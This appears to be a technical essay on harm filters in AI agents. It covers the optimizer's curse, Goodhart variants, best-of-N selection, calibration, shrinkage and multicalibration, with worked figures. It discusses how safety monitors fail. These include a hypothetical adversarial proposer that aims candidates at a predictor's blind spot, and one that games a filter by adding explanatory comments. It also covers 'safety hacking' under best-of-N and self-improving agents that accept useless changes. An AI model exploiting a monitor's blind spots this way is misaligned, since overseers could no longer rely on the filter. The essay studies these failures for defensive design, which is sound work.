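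A real predictor may have both ordinary errors and a blind spot. In the example above with normal errors, 5% of candidates are harmful. If a further 0.1% are harmful but always get the best scores, the residual risk is about 5.1% with one candidate, 1.1% with ten and 10% with a hundred. The first few extra candidates reduce the risk because the predictor can usually tell ordinary harmful actions from harmless ones. After that, enlarging the pool mainly makes it more likely to include a candidate from the blind spot.

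A designer could easily miss this in testing. A random sample of 500 candidates would have a 61% chance of containing no example of the blind spot, and a test that stopped at ten candidates per task would show a large improvement over using a single candidate.

### The four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways that selecting on a measure can separate it from the goal. These cases fall into different categories of that classification.

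In the **regressional** variant of Goodhart's law, the measure equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for noise. The normal model is the standard example. The heavy-tailed result is also regressional, because its errors are independent of true safety. Manheim and Garrabrant say that this variant can't be avoided with an inexact measure, though in their simple model the selected cases are still better than average.

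**Extremal failure** occurs when selection pushes the measure into a region where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low above the speeds it was designed for, so the most dangerous winds look milder than they are. The same kind of failure occurs when a harm predictor's lowest estimates fall in a blind spot. This can happen because the predictor learned a simplified rule from ordinary actions, or because unusual actions follow different rules. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of AI agents, describes extremal failure as harder to anticipate than regressional failure, because the system's behaviour changes sharply as it scales up.

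In **causal Goodhart**, someone intervenes in a way that changes the measure without changing the goal. A predictor may have learned that commands with clear explanatory comments are usually safe, because careful engineers write both clear comments and safe commands. If the designer then tells the proposer to add a comment to every command, the harm estimates fall but the commands are no safer. Selection alone can also exploit this kind of correlation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, describe a scorer that has learned to favour long answers because informative answers tend to be long. Choosing the top-scoring answer then yields longer answers that are no better, and they expect the result to look much like regressional Goodhart.

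In the **adversarial** variant, another agent with different goals exploits the measure. In a generate-and-filter design, that agent would be the proposer. If it learned where the blind spot was and aimed 10% of its candidates there, then with ten candidates the risk in the bottom row of the last table would rise from 1% to 65%. Gao and colleagues did not expect this variant in their experiments because their models were too weak for it, and they warned against extrapolating their results to stronger models.

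When harmful candidates get the same estimates as harmless ones, the predictor misses them, but selection doesn't make them more common, so this is not a Goodhart effect.

### What tails do harm estimates have?

The choice of scale seems to matter. An error in a probability can't exceed one, so its distribution can't have a heavy tail, but an error in log-odds has no such limit. If an action has an even chance of causing harm and the predictor puts the chance at one in a million, the error is about 0.5 as a probability but 13.8 in log-odds.

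The actor picks the same candidate whether the estimates are probabilities or log-odds, because the candidate with the lowest probability also has the lowest log-odds. Converting the estimates to probabilities therefore can't make the choice safer. Kwa and colleagues note that a designer can sometimes avoid catastrophic Goodhart in training by rescaling a heavy-tailed reward or limiting its range. When the actor picks the lowest estimate, limiting the range helps only if it creates ties. If the system treated every estimate below 1% as equal and picked among them at random, it would again be taking any action that passes the filter.

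Log-odds are the more informative scale for judging how rare large errors are. If errors are normal with a standard deviation of one, the chance of an error of at least 13.8 is less than one in 10⁴². Yet a single unfamiliar type of attack, confidently rated as safe, could produce such an error. The normal model therefore seems unlikely to hold far into the tail, even if it describes ordinary errors well.

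The outcome also depends on the tail of true safety. Some candidates, such as reading a public file, may have extremely low true log-odds of harm. If such candidates are common enough and the predictor recognises them, they will have the lowest estimates and the actor will choose a safe action. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* points out that the theorem can be reversed: if V has a sufficiently heavier tail than X, extreme scores reflect true value and the average error returns to zero.

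Direct measurements are scarce. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models. One of them, the seven-billion-parameter Starling model, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 passages written by a chat model, but the distribution of its scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens was ambiguous. Random samples rarely reach the far tail, so they also searched for text with unusually high scores, but the highest scores they found were modest. This suggests light tails, but they measured scores rather than errors, and neither model was a harm predictor.

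Light-tailed errors would not settle the question anyway. Gao and colleagues found that selecting hard on small reward models eventually lowered true quality, which should not happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors were not independent of quality. For a harm filter, finding out which harmful actions receive the lowest estimates is therefore more urgent than measuring the overall shape of the errors.

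## What happens when the actor takes the most useful action that passes?

If harmful actions tend to look more useful than harmless ones among the candidates that pass, each extra candidate makes the actor more likely to take a harmful action that the predictor missed. In the example below, this residual risk rises from 0.12% with one passing candidate to 13% with a thousand. If usefulness is unrelated to harm among the candidates that pass, the number of candidates doesn't affect the risk.

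Of the three selection rules, this one is closest to how a working agent behaves. Users want the plan that best achieves their goal, and the filter only rules some plans out. Once an action is under the threshold, its harm estimate has no effect on the choice. With a threshold of 2%, a slightly more useful action with an estimated harm of 1.9% is chosen over one with an estimate of 0.01%.

### Usefulness unrelated to harm

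In this section, N is the number of candidates that pass the filter. Suppose each of these is harmful with probability p, and the actor takes the one with the highest score on a separate measure of usefulness. If the score is independent of harm, the chosen action is as likely to be harmful as a passing candidate picked at random. That probability is p, whatever the value of N. With the error rates used earlier, p is 0.12%.

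The optimizer's curse still affects the usefulness score, which disappoints the user but does not add to the harm.

Usefulness only has to be independent of harm among the candidates that pass, so the only harmful actions whose usefulness matters are the ones the predictor misses. Deleting a whole directory may be both the fastest and the most dangerous way to free disk space, but that doesn't matter if the predictor reliably blocks it.

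### When harmful actions are more useful

Now suppose that usefulness is normally distributed with variance 1, with a mean of 0 for harmless candidates and 2 for harmful ones. A typical harmful candidate is then about as useful as the best of 30 harmless ones.

To find the residual risk, take one passing candidate. It is harmful with probability p, and it wins if it is more useful than the other N − 1. Since any of the N candidates could be the winner,

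residual risk = N × p × w(N),

where w(N) is the chance that a given harmful candidate beats all the others. If φ is the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution, then

w(N) = ∫ φ(x − 2) F(x)^(N−1) dx, with F(x) = (1 − p)Φ(x) + pΦ(x − 2).

Here x is the harmful candidate's usefulness, and F(x) is the chance that another passing candidate is less useful than that. Numerical integration with p = 100/85,600 gives these values:

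| N | Expected number of harmful candidates, N × p | Chance that a given harmful one wins, w(N) | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 100% | 0.12% |
| 10 | 0.012 | 67% | 0.8% |
| 100 | 0.12 | 32% | 3.7% |
| 1,000 | 1.2 | 11% | 13% |
| 10,000 | 11.7 | 2.9% | 34% |

As N grows, each harmful candidate becomes less likely to be chosen, but that chance falls more slowly than the number of harmful candidates rises, because harmful candidates are overrepresented at the top of the usefulness range. At a usefulness of x, the density of the harmful group is e^(2x−2) times that of the harmless group. The most useful of 1,000 harmless candidates has an average usefulness of 3.24, where this ratio is 88. The ratio increases with x without limit, so the risk approaches 100% as N grows.

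A smaller difference in usefulness has a much smaller effect. If the harmful candidates' mean usefulness is 1 instead of 2, the risk is 0.4% for N = 10, 1.0% for 100, 1.9% for 1,000 and 3.4% for 10,000. If harmful candidates are less useful on average than harmless ones, with the same variance, the risk falls as N grows.

Large searches also bring little extra benefit. The expected maximum of N standard normal draws is at most √(2 ln N), a standard bound that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses to analyse this kind of selection. Increasing the number of candidates from 1,000 to 10,000 raises the average usefulness of the best harmless one only from 3.24 to 3.85, while the residual risk rises from 13% to 34%.

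### Why harmful actions can look more useful

Precautions often take time or money, so an action that skips them can score higher. For example, an agent finishes sooner if it doesn't make a backup. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a related problem. If a designer blocks the action that best serves a goal because it is harmful, the next-best action may be a very similar one that the block doesn't cover. The bandit experiment in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) is an extreme case in which reward and harm coincide.

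In *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*, Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict whether an engineering design would meet a physical requirement, such as the minimum water pressure in a pipe network. An optimizer then looked for the cheapest design that the model accepted. On three test problems, 49%, 37% and 51% of the chosen designs broke the real requirement. Adding a safety margin large enough to cover the model's error on about 90% of random designs barely changed the violation rates, to 49%, 35% and 49%.

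Low cost stands in for usefulness here, and minimizing cost pushes the optimizer towards designs that only just meet the predicted requirement. To check that this caused the violations, Thind and colleagues added a penalty that pulled the optimizer towards a design well inside the limits. With the strongest penalty, the margin covered the model's error on every chosen design in 28 of 30 runs. Searching a continuous range of designs is an extreme case of a large N, so these violation rates may be higher than a modest number of samples would produce.

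The actor can also choose harmful actions that aren't useful, if the usefulness score is less reliable for them. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) simulates this case. 39% of candidates are safe and pass the filter, 1% are unsafe and pass, and the filter correctly blocks the other 60%. Among those that pass, the safe candidates have a true usefulness of 0.8 and the unsafe ones 0.2, but the score's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 for the safe candidates and 1.0 for the unsafe ones.

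The system took the highest-scoring candidate that passed. As the number of generated candidates rose from one to 8,192, the chance that the chosen candidate was unsafe rose from 2.3% to 99.96%, and its average true usefulness fell from 0.79 to 0.20. When Wachi and colleagues set both standard deviations to 0.2, the risk fell to zero by 32 candidates. When the unsafe candidates' standard deviation was 0.6, the risk was 70% at 8,192 candidates.

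The spread of the errors matters so much because only the highest scores compete in a large search. The paper proves that if the errors have normal tails, and the tail is wider for unsafe candidates, the probability of choosing an unsafe candidate approaches 1 as N grows. This holds even if every unsafe candidate is less useful than every safe one, provided that true usefulness has a limited range. Comparing only the average scores of the two groups would not reveal this risk.

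Different scorers can therefore produce opposite trends with the same filter. Wachi and colleagues also generated 256 language-model answers to each of 714 adversarial prompts, passed them through a safety filter and selected the answer that a reward model scored highest. With one reward model, the share of selected answers that a separate classifier judged unsafe rose from 9.1% for one candidate to 13.4% for 256. With another, it fell from 9.1% to 6.8%. The answers, filter verdicts and safety labels were the same in both cases. The second result is encouraging, but the decline might not continue beyond the candidate counts they tried.

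The most useful actions may be harmful on some of a deployed system's tasks and harmless on others. Wachi and colleagues show that if the harmful actions have the heavier tail of scores on a fraction ρ of tasks, the overall risk eventually reaches at least ρ.

### The N-fold ceiling

However strong the link between usefulness and harm, selection can raise the risk only so far. The system can execute a harmful action only if at least one passing candidate is harmful. If the N candidates are independent, then for any selection rule

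residual risk ≤ 1 − (1 − p)^N ≤ Np.

The first inequality holds because the middle expression is the chance that the pool contains a harmful candidate, and the actor can choose a harmful action only if the pool contains one. The second holds because the chance that at least one of N events happens can't exceed the sum of their chances. So choosing among N candidates can make the harmful share at most N times as large, even if the selection rule picks a harmful action whenever there is one.

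When p is 0.12%, the tighter limit, 1 − (1 − p)^N, is 1.2% for 10 candidates, 11% for 100, 69% for 1,000 and almost 100% for 10,000. The limit is therefore most useful for small searches. A designer who knows p and allows only 10 candidates can keep the risk below 1.2% without knowing how usefulness relates to harm.

The tighter limit can't be improved without further assumptions. Wachi and colleagues construct a case with two possible outputs, both of which pass the filter. Each candidate has probability ε of being the unsafe output, which scores slightly higher, so the system chooses it whenever it appears. With N candidates, the risk is exactly 1 − (1 − ε)^N. If ε is one in 10,000, about 30,000 candidates make an unsafe choice 95% likely. The average errors of the safety model and the usefulness score both approach zero as ε does, so a low average error doesn't rule this case out.

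### What a better predictor gains

Suppose an improved predictor misses 1% of harmful candidates instead of 2%, with the same false-alarm rate. Of 100,000 candidates, 50 harmful and 85,500 harmless ones now pass, so p falls to 0.058%. If the remaining misses are as useful as the earlier ones were, the calculation above gives these results:

| N | Residual risk with a 2% miss rate | Residual risk with a 1% miss rate |
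|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12% | 0.06% |
| 10 | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 3.7% | 1.9% |
| 1,000 | 13% | 6.7% |
| 10,000 | 34% | 19% |

Halving the miss rate halves the risk when the risk is small, and cuts it by somewhat less than half when the risk is large. A larger search can cancel this gain, since the risk with the better predictor returns to 13% at about 4,000 candidates.

The gain also depends on which misses the improvement removes. At N = 1,000, the winner almost always has a usefulness above 2. If the better predictor catches the half of the misses with a usefulness above 2, the risk falls almost to zero, because the remaining misses hardly ever win. If it catches the half below 2, the risk stays at 13%. Both predictors have a miss rate of 1%, so they would score the same on a test that weights all harmful candidates equally. The designer should therefore measure the miss rate separately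 for the most useful candidates.

A similar problem appears in materials research. *When High Capacity Becomes Undeployable* (2026) describes a search for sorbents, materials that capture carbon dioxide from the air. The search favours high capacity, but some high-capacity recipes need more active material than the pores of the support can hold. A stricter filter, which kept only candidates with at least a 95% predicted probability of being feasible, did not reduce the share of the best designs that were infeasible.

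The researchers got better results when they included the uncertainty in the pore-volume data in the feasibility estimate and required a probability of at least 90%. Physically inconsistent designs fell to 26% of those the search evaluated, with little loss of capacity. The first filter had required more confidence, but its model left out this important source of error.

### Fixed and trained proposers

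All the calculations so far assume that the proposer draws every candidate from the same distribution, whatever the filter does. A designer can also use the filter and the usefulness score to train the proposer, which changes that distribution. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, draws the same distinction for reward models, which can rank answers the language model has already produced, as in best-of-N selection, or serve as the objective for training it.

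Suppose a proposer learns only from the filter's verdicts and comes to reproduce exactly the mix of candidates that pass. If the predictor always gives the same action the same estimate, every candidate now passes, including the harmful ones. The harmful share of candidates falls from 5% to 0.12%, but the filter's miss rate rises from 2% to 100%. The system is as safe as it was with the old proposer and the filter, but removing the filter would now make no difference. Multiplying the new harmful share by the old miss rate would give a risk of about 0.002%, some fifty times too low.

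Next, suppose training rewards usefulness as well. In each round, the current proposer draws ten passing candidates, and the next proposer learns to imitate the most useful of them. The best of ten candidates, each of which is the best of ten, is the best of 100. After three rounds, a single candidate is equivalent to the best of 1,000 from the original proposer. In the worked example, such a candidate is harmful 13% of the time.

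The ceiling still holds for the trained proposer, but p is now 13% instead of 0.12%. With ten candidates, the original ceiling of 1.2% would be far too low. The actual risk would be 34%, the same as for 10,000 candidates from the original proposer, even though the designer would never have drawn more than ten at a time. Real training imitates its targets imperfectly and generalizes across tasks, so the true shift could be smaller or larger.

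Developers often limit how far training moves a model by capping the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. This cap doesn't restore the N-fold ceiling on growth in the harmful share. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bounds the divergence from best-of-N selection at ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.40 for N = 10. Selecting the best of ten can raise a harmful share of 0.12% to at most 1.2%, but a trained proposer with the same divergence could, in the worst case, have a harmful share of about 30%. The KL divergence is an average over all the new proposer's outputs, so a cap on it allows a very large increase in one rare kind of action if the rest change little.

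The bound can also overstate how far selection has moved the distribution. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives an example in which the true divergence never exceeds ln 2 (about 0.69), while the bound grows without limit as N grows. A designer who used the bound to match a training limit to a given N might therefore allow more change than selection caused.

Some training methods build a harm limit into the objective. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) trains a language model to maximize a learned reward while keeping an upper confidence bound on its average harm below a limit. The bound is computed from the trained model's own responses, so it reflects how training has changed what the model produces. But the harm scores come from a learned cost model. The bound accounts for the chance that a sample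 of responses looked unusually safe, but not for harm that the cost model consistently underrates.

If the search is long enough, a useless change can pass a fixed threshold even when the proposer doesn't learn from earlier verdicts. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) studies AI agents that test proposed changes to themselves on a benchmark and keep those that score well enough. It analyses a proposer that ignores all earlier verdicts and submits only changes with no real benefit. If the acceptance threshold, measured on a logarithmic scale of evidence, stays below a fixed fraction of the logarithm of the number of changes tested, the agent almost certainly accepts a useless change eventually. To prevent this, the threshold must rise as the search continues.

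Agents that revise their actions after a rejection, as in *OSGuard*, fall between a fixed proposer and a trained one. If pᵢ is the probability that the i-th candidate is harmful and passes, the risk of taking a harmful action is at most p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N. These terms are equal for a fixed proposer, but an agent that learns from rejections can make the later ones larger. Wachi and colleagues restrict their theory to independent samples. They suggest adaptive search may amplify a filter's errors more than independent sampling does, but have not shown this.

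The Scientist AI proposal rules out training the predictor on consequences, but does not necessarily rule it out for the proposer. Bengio and colleagues (2026) require every selection step outside the predictor to follow explicit, audited criteria. An auditor could then confirm that the system picks the most useful action that passes, but would still need data to learn whether the most useful actions are harmful ones that the predictor missed. The paper's guarantees do not cover agents built on top of the predictor or queries designed to mislead it.

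## Which kind of calibration protects the actions that are chosen?

Calibration protects the chosen action only if it holds among actions with the same features that led to the choice. Average calibration doesn't ensure this, because the selection rule may more often pick a kind of action whose harm the predictor underestimates. An ideal Bayesian predictor that used all the information behind the choice would not be subject to the optimizer's curse, however many candidates it scored. Real predictors fall short of that ideal, and serious harm is often too rare for a designer to measure how far short they fall.

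### When the estimate holds for the chosen action

Suppose the predictor reports exact posterior probabilities. It starts from the correct prior, which describes how harm varies across candidates before any evidence comes in, and updates on the evidence by Bayes' rule. Let D be all the evidence it has used, let H(*i*) be 1 if candidate *i* would cause harm and 0 otherwise, and let q(*i*) be its estimate, Pr(H(*i*) = 1 | D). The system then picks a candidate *k* using only D. Once D is fixed, *k* is fixed as well, so

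E[H(*k*) | D] = q(*k*), and, averaging over D, E[H(*k*)] = E[q(*k*)].

The left side of the last equation is the residual risk, and the right side is the average estimate for the chosen action. Neither N nor the selection rule appears in the equation. If the system executed only actions with an estimate of 0.1% or less, at most 0.1% of them would be harmful, whether it searched ten candidates or a million.

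*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) proves an equivalent result for online experiments. Selecting cases by their estimates does not change the proportions of good and bad cases among those with the same estimate and the same supporting evidence.

Smith and Winkler explain why posterior expectations avoid the disappointment that the earlier proof showed for unbiased estimates, in a passage that a reader quotes beneath *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. An unbiased estimate is right on average conditional on the true value, while a posterior expectation is right on average conditional on the set of estimates. The decision maker knows the estimates but not the true values when she chooses, so only the second property helps her.

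### Shrinkage

If the prior and the errors are both normal, the adjustment that Smith and Winkler recommend is a weighted average:

adjusted estimate = w × raw estimate + (1 − w) × prior mean, with w = T/(S + T).

As before, T is the variance of the true values and S is the variance of the errors. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage because it pulls each estimate towards the prior mean. The pull is stronger when the estimate is noisier.

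In the earlier normal model, S and T are both one and the average candidate has a 5% chance of harm. The lowest of 100 raw estimates is about 0.15%. Because w is one half, the formula moves the log-odds of that estimate halfway back to the average, which gives about 0.9% and matches the true figure in the earlier table. (The posterior probability is slightly higher, about 1.1%, because riskier possibilities count for more when averaging probabilities than when averaging log-odds.) A filter with a threshold of 0.5% would pass the action based on the raw estimate but block it based on the adjusted one.

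When every estimate is equally noisy, shrinkage changes which candidates pass the filter but not how they rank. When the noise is unequal, shrinkage can change the ranking too. Suppose one candidate has a raw harm estimate of 0.15% with an error variance of 4, and another has 0.5% with an error variance of 0.25. After shrinkage, the first is at 2.5% and the second at 0.8%, so the second is the safer choice. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post on Smith and Winkler's paper, proves that choosing by posterior expectations does at least as well on average as choosing by raw estimates.

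### A wrong prior or an approximate posterior

The proof takes one expectation using the predictor's prior and another using the real distribution of harm, and it works only if the two distributions match. Ben-Haim objects that the Bayesian remedy requires someone to supply these distributions.

A wrong prior mean shifts every estimate by the same amount at any N, but assuming too large a prior variance causes an underestimate that grows with N. Suppose the designer fitted the prior to an old proposer whose average candidate had a 1% chance of harm, and the new proposer's average is 5%. In the normal model, every estimate is then too low by about 0.8 in log-odds, which understates the odds of harm by a factor of 2.3. Now suppose the mean is right but the predictor assumes the prior variance T is 4 when it is really 1. It gives the raw estimate a weight of 0.8 instead of 0.5, and 60% of the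 original curse remains. The underestimate in log-odds is about 0.7 with 10 candidates, 1.1 with 100 and 1.4 with 1,000.

A very wide prior, which statisticians often use to express ignorance, leaves the raw estimates almost unadjusted. Rasines and Young (2020), in *Bayesian Selective Inference*, explain that such a prior isn't neutral under selection, because it amounts to a belief that the true values are probably so large that selection hardly matters. They conclude that the prior influences a selected estimate more than it influences one that the analyst planned to report anyway.

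One remedy is to estimate the prior from past cases. Mudd and colleagues did this at Meta and compared methods on 167 experiments that the company later repeated. Ordinary shrinkage brought the raw estimates 12% closer to the repeat results, and their own method brought them 21% closer. In simulations, though, ordinary shrinkage did worse than no adjustment when the true effects had very heavy tails, because it shrank large, real effects too much.

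Their method avoids this by shrinking extreme estimates very little, which makes sense if extreme results are usually real. It would be a poor choice for a harm filter with a blind spot, because the lowest estimates need the most adjustment. Another option is to take the highest harm estimate across several plausible theories instead of relying on a single prior.

Even with the right prior, a neural network can only approximate the exact posterior. Its approximation errors act like the noise in the normal model, so the optimizer's curse returns and is as large as the earlier result gives for noise of the same variance.

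### Information the predictor ignored

The immunity result also fails if the selection rule uses information that the predictor didn't use. In the earlier search for the most useful action that passes, a predictor that gave every passing candidate an estimate of 0.12% would be perfectly calibrated, because 0.12% of them are harmful. But the most useful of 1,000 is harmful 13% of the time.

A predictor that also took the usefulness score *x* into account would multiply the odds of harm by e^(2x−2). Its estimate would be 0.016% for a candidate with a usefulness of 0, and about 9% for one with a usefulness of 3.24, the average for the best of 1,000 harmless candidates. A 1% threshold on this estimate would keep the residual risk below 1% at any N, but it would block everything with a usefulness above about 2.1, including the most useful harmless actions.

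The direction of the error depends on how the ignored information relates to the outcome. Mudd and colleagues simulated a company that launches a product change only if it does well on two measures, then estimates its effect on one of them. When the measures were strongly correlated, ordinary shrinkage reduced the estimate too much, because success on the second measure was evidence that the effect was real. Similarly, if more useful actions tend to be more harmful, a harm predictor that ignores usefulness will underestimate the harm of the chosen actions.

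In the mix of tasks from the discussion of retries, every candidate is harmful on 5% of tasks and none are on the rest. The predictor misses 2% of harmful candidates and rejects 10% of safe ones, and its errors are independent. Each earlier rejection therefore also makes it more likely that the task has no safe solution.

| First candidate to pass | Chance that it is harmful |
|---|---|
| 1st | 0.12% |
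| 2nd | 1.1% |
| 3rd | 10% |
| 4th | 52% |

A predictor that scores each candidate on its own would give all four the same estimate. If it took the rejections into account, the fourth would fail any sensible threshold. So the immunity result can also fail under the rule of taking any action that passes, even though that rule doesn't use a separate score.

A similar error arises if an agent resubmits one action until it passes. Suppose the predictor scores the same action ten times with fresh errors, and the system keeps the lowest score and shrinks it as if it were the only one. In the normal model, an average action with a 5% chance of harm would get an estimate of about 2.4%. Conditioning on all ten scores would remove the bias.

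*Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (Yekutieli, 2008) argues that Bayesian estimates need correcting for selection in cases like this, where the quantity of interest stays fixed while the data vary. Rasines and Young illustrate the distinction with university admissions. Using admitted students' exam grades to estimate each student's ability requires no correction, but using the same grades to estimate the average ability of everyone who took the exam does.

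### Why average calibration is too weak

Suppose the predictor estimates a 0.1% chance of harm for each of 10,000 actions, and 10 of them are harmful. It is perfectly calibrated on these actions overall. But 100 of the actions are of an unusual kind, such as commands that edit a backup schedule, and 5 of those are harmful. The unusual actions are therefore harmful 5% of the time, and the other 9,900 about 0.05% of the time.

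The unusual actions carry a 5% risk of harm, but the predictor estimates 0.1%. Suppose a user's goal favours these actions, so the system executes one whenever the pool contains one. The residual risk is then 0.1% with one candidate, 0.5% with ten, 3.2% with 100 and 5% with 1,000, even though the predictor is perfectly calibrated over all candidates in each case.

Even the exact Bayesian result holds only on average. Rasines and Young simulated a quantity with a standard normal prior and a measurement error of variance 0.2, and kept only the cases with a positive measurement. Intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time did so on average over the selected cases, but not for every true value. For a true value of −0.5, the calculated rate is only 57%. In a harm filter, the equivalent case is a worse-than-average action that passes because a prediction error makes it look safer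 than it is. The predictor can underestimate the harm of such actions, overestimate the harm of others, and still be right on average.

### Multicalibration

The natural remedy is to require calibration within groups of actions as well as overall. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues call this multicalibration in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017). They were concerned with fairness. For example, a lender's model might assign everyone in a poor community the same low chance of repaying a loan. That estimate may match the community's average, but it hurts the members who would repay.

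The designer chooses a set of groups, which may overlap, and a tolerance α. The predictor is multicalibrated if, within each group, the cases with a given estimate have an average true probability within α of that estimate. The algorithm finds a group and an estimate where the predictions are off by too much, corrects them, and repeats until no such errors remain.

In the example above, if the unusual actions were one of the groups and α were 0.5%, the predictor would have to rate them at about 5% on average. With an α of 5%, it could still rate them at 0.1%. A harm filter therefore needs a tolerance well below the level of harm that matters.

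Multicalibration can protect a search for the most useful action. Suppose the candidates for a task are independent. Whether one is chosen then depends on its own harm estimate and usefulness, and on other candidates that carry no information about its harm. So among candidates with the same estimate and usefulness, those chosen are harmful as often as those rejected. A predictor that is calibrated within every narrow band of usefulness therefore stays calibrated after selection, for any number of candidates N.

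The catch is the amount of data. If each group makes up at least a share γ of all cases, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a number of labelled examples proportional to

log(number of groups) / (α^5.5 × γ^1.5)

is enough. The number of groups hardly matters, but the other terms do. With α and γ both at 1%, the denominator alone contributes a factor of 10¹⁴. This is an upper limit, and a practical method may need far fewer. But the winner of a search among N candidates tends to come from the top 1/N of the usefulness range, so the group that matters shrinks as the search grows. If γ is 1/N, the bound rises about 32-fold for every tenfold increase in N.

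The formal definition of multicalibration also exempts a small fraction of each group, because some estimates are too uncommon to check. An actor that takes the action rated safest tends to choose actions with uncommon, very low estimates, so its choices may fall within the exemption. No algorithm can calibrate a group that the available data don't identify, either. If nothing in the predictor's input distinguishes a command that edits a backup schedule from a harmless one, multicalibration offers no protection.

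Computing time is also a limit, because the general algorithm's running time grows in proportion to the number of groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that under standard cryptographic assumptions, no method can avoid this growth entirely. Accuracy is less of a worry, since they prove that a multicalibrated predictor can have an average squared error at most 6α above that of the best predictor in a chosen comparison set.

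### Decision calibration

Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, define calibration by the losses that decisions incur. They start with a set of loss functions and a set of rules for turning predictions into decisions. A predictor is decision calibrated if, for each combination of loss function and rule, the average loss computed from its predictions equals the average loss that actually occurs. A decision maker whose loss function is in the set can then work out her average loss in advance, and she can't do better by following the rule that suits someone else's loss function.

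Decision calibration is mainly attractive for predictions with many possible outcomes. The data needed for full calibration over all combinations of probabilities grows exponentially with the number of outcomes, while the data needed for decision calibration grows only polynomially in the number of outcomes and available decisions. A harm predictor might use it to give separate probabilities for data loss, a privacy breach and a service outage, so that operators who weigh these harms differently could each rely on their own weighted totals. It may still require a lot of computation, since *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that decision calibration is computationally inefficient even with only two possible decisions.

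For a filter that predicts a single harm and either passes or blocks each action, decision calibration over all loss functions is the same as ordinary calibration, which the predictor in the 10,000-action example satisfies. Zhao and colleagues note that their definition covers only rules that act on the prediction alone, and they refer readers to multicalibration for rules that use other features of the case. Choosing the most useful action that passes the filter is a rule of the second kind, because it also depends on how useful each action is.

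### Calibration after selection

A designer can also check calibration on the chosen actions. The predictor is calibrated after selection if one in a thousand of the chosen actions with an estimate of 0.1% is harmful, and the harm rate matches the estimate at every other value too. This is the property the user needs, and checking it doesn't require guessing which groups the selection rule will favour.

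However, calibration on the chosen actions depends on the whole system. Changing the proposer, the usefulness score, the threshold or the number of candidates, N, can change which actions the system chooses, so a designer who measured calibration at N = 10 would have to measure it again at N = 100. Conformal methods, which set the threshold from held-out cases, have the same problem if those cases did not go through the same selection. Collecting the data also takes more work, because a search over 1,000 candidates yields only one chosen action to label.

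The evaluation has to be separate from the selection. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* shows that if a designer chooses an option using one set of estimates and evaluates it using a second, independent set, the second estimate is unbiased for the chosen option. Machine-learning engineers choose a model on one part of their data and test it on another for the same reason. But a second harm predictor that misses the same harms as the first isn't independent in this sense, so the designer needs to check the chosen action against its true outcome or use a different kind of check.

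A system can have accurate harm estimates for the actions it chooses and still choose badly. If every action it takes has a 5% chance of harm and the predictor estimates 5%, the predictor is perfectly calibrated after selection, even if safer actions were available. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a study of randomized experiments, distinguishes correcting the estimate for a selected winner from minimizing regret, the loss from not picking the best option. It finds that the best correction depends on which of these goals the decision maker has.

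### How much data rare harms require

Suppose a designer wants to show that the filter's miss rate is below 0.1%, and tests it on *n* independent harmful examples without seeing a miss. If the true miss rate were 0.1%, the chance of that result would be 0.999^n. For 95% confidence, that chance must be at most 5%, which takes 2,995 examples. If the test has one miss, the designer needs about 4,700 examples in total.

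A designer who wants the same assurance for separate groups needs this many examples for each group. With 100 kinds of action and 3,000 harmful examples of each, the total is 300,000. If the designer wants to be 95% confident about all 100 at once, a standard correction for multiple tests raises the total to about 760,000. The examples must also be independent. If 3,000 test cases are rewordings of 30 attacks, they may provide little more information about the miss rate than 30 cases would.

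Testing on harmful examples is still more efficient than waiting for harm among the actions that pass. If 5% of candidates are harmful and the false-alarm rate is 10%, a miss rate of 0.1% means that about 0.006% of passing actions are harmful. Establishing that figure from passing actions alone would take about 51,000 of them, none harmful. By the ceiling given earlier, the risk would then be at most 0.06% for a search among 10 independent passing candidates and at most 5.7% for a search among 1,000.

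Checking the calibration of low estimates is just as hard. In the 10,000-action example, 10 harmful actions give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.05% to 0.18% for the true rate. For the unusual kind, with 5 harmful actions in 100, the interval is about 1.6% to 11%. An estimate of 0.1% is therefore too low for this group, but the designer would discover this only by examining the group separately and labeling all 100 cases.

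### Measured calibration of safety classifiers

Language-model safety classifiers have shown errors far larger than the estimates in these examples. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) used 12 public datasets to test nine open models that label text as safe or unsafe. Six of the models classified users' requests, and all nine classified chatbots' responses. The researchers obtained a probability from each model by comparing the scores it gave to the words for the two labels.

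The calibration measure was expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by the number of predictions in each. The results for requests varied widely from one dataset to another.

| Classifier | Average calibration error | Lowest and highest on a single dataset |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 14.4% | 4.4% and 33.8% |
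| Llama-Guard3 | 16.1% | 7.6% and 33.4% |
| Aegis-Guard-Permissive | 22.0% | 8.2% and 59.4% |
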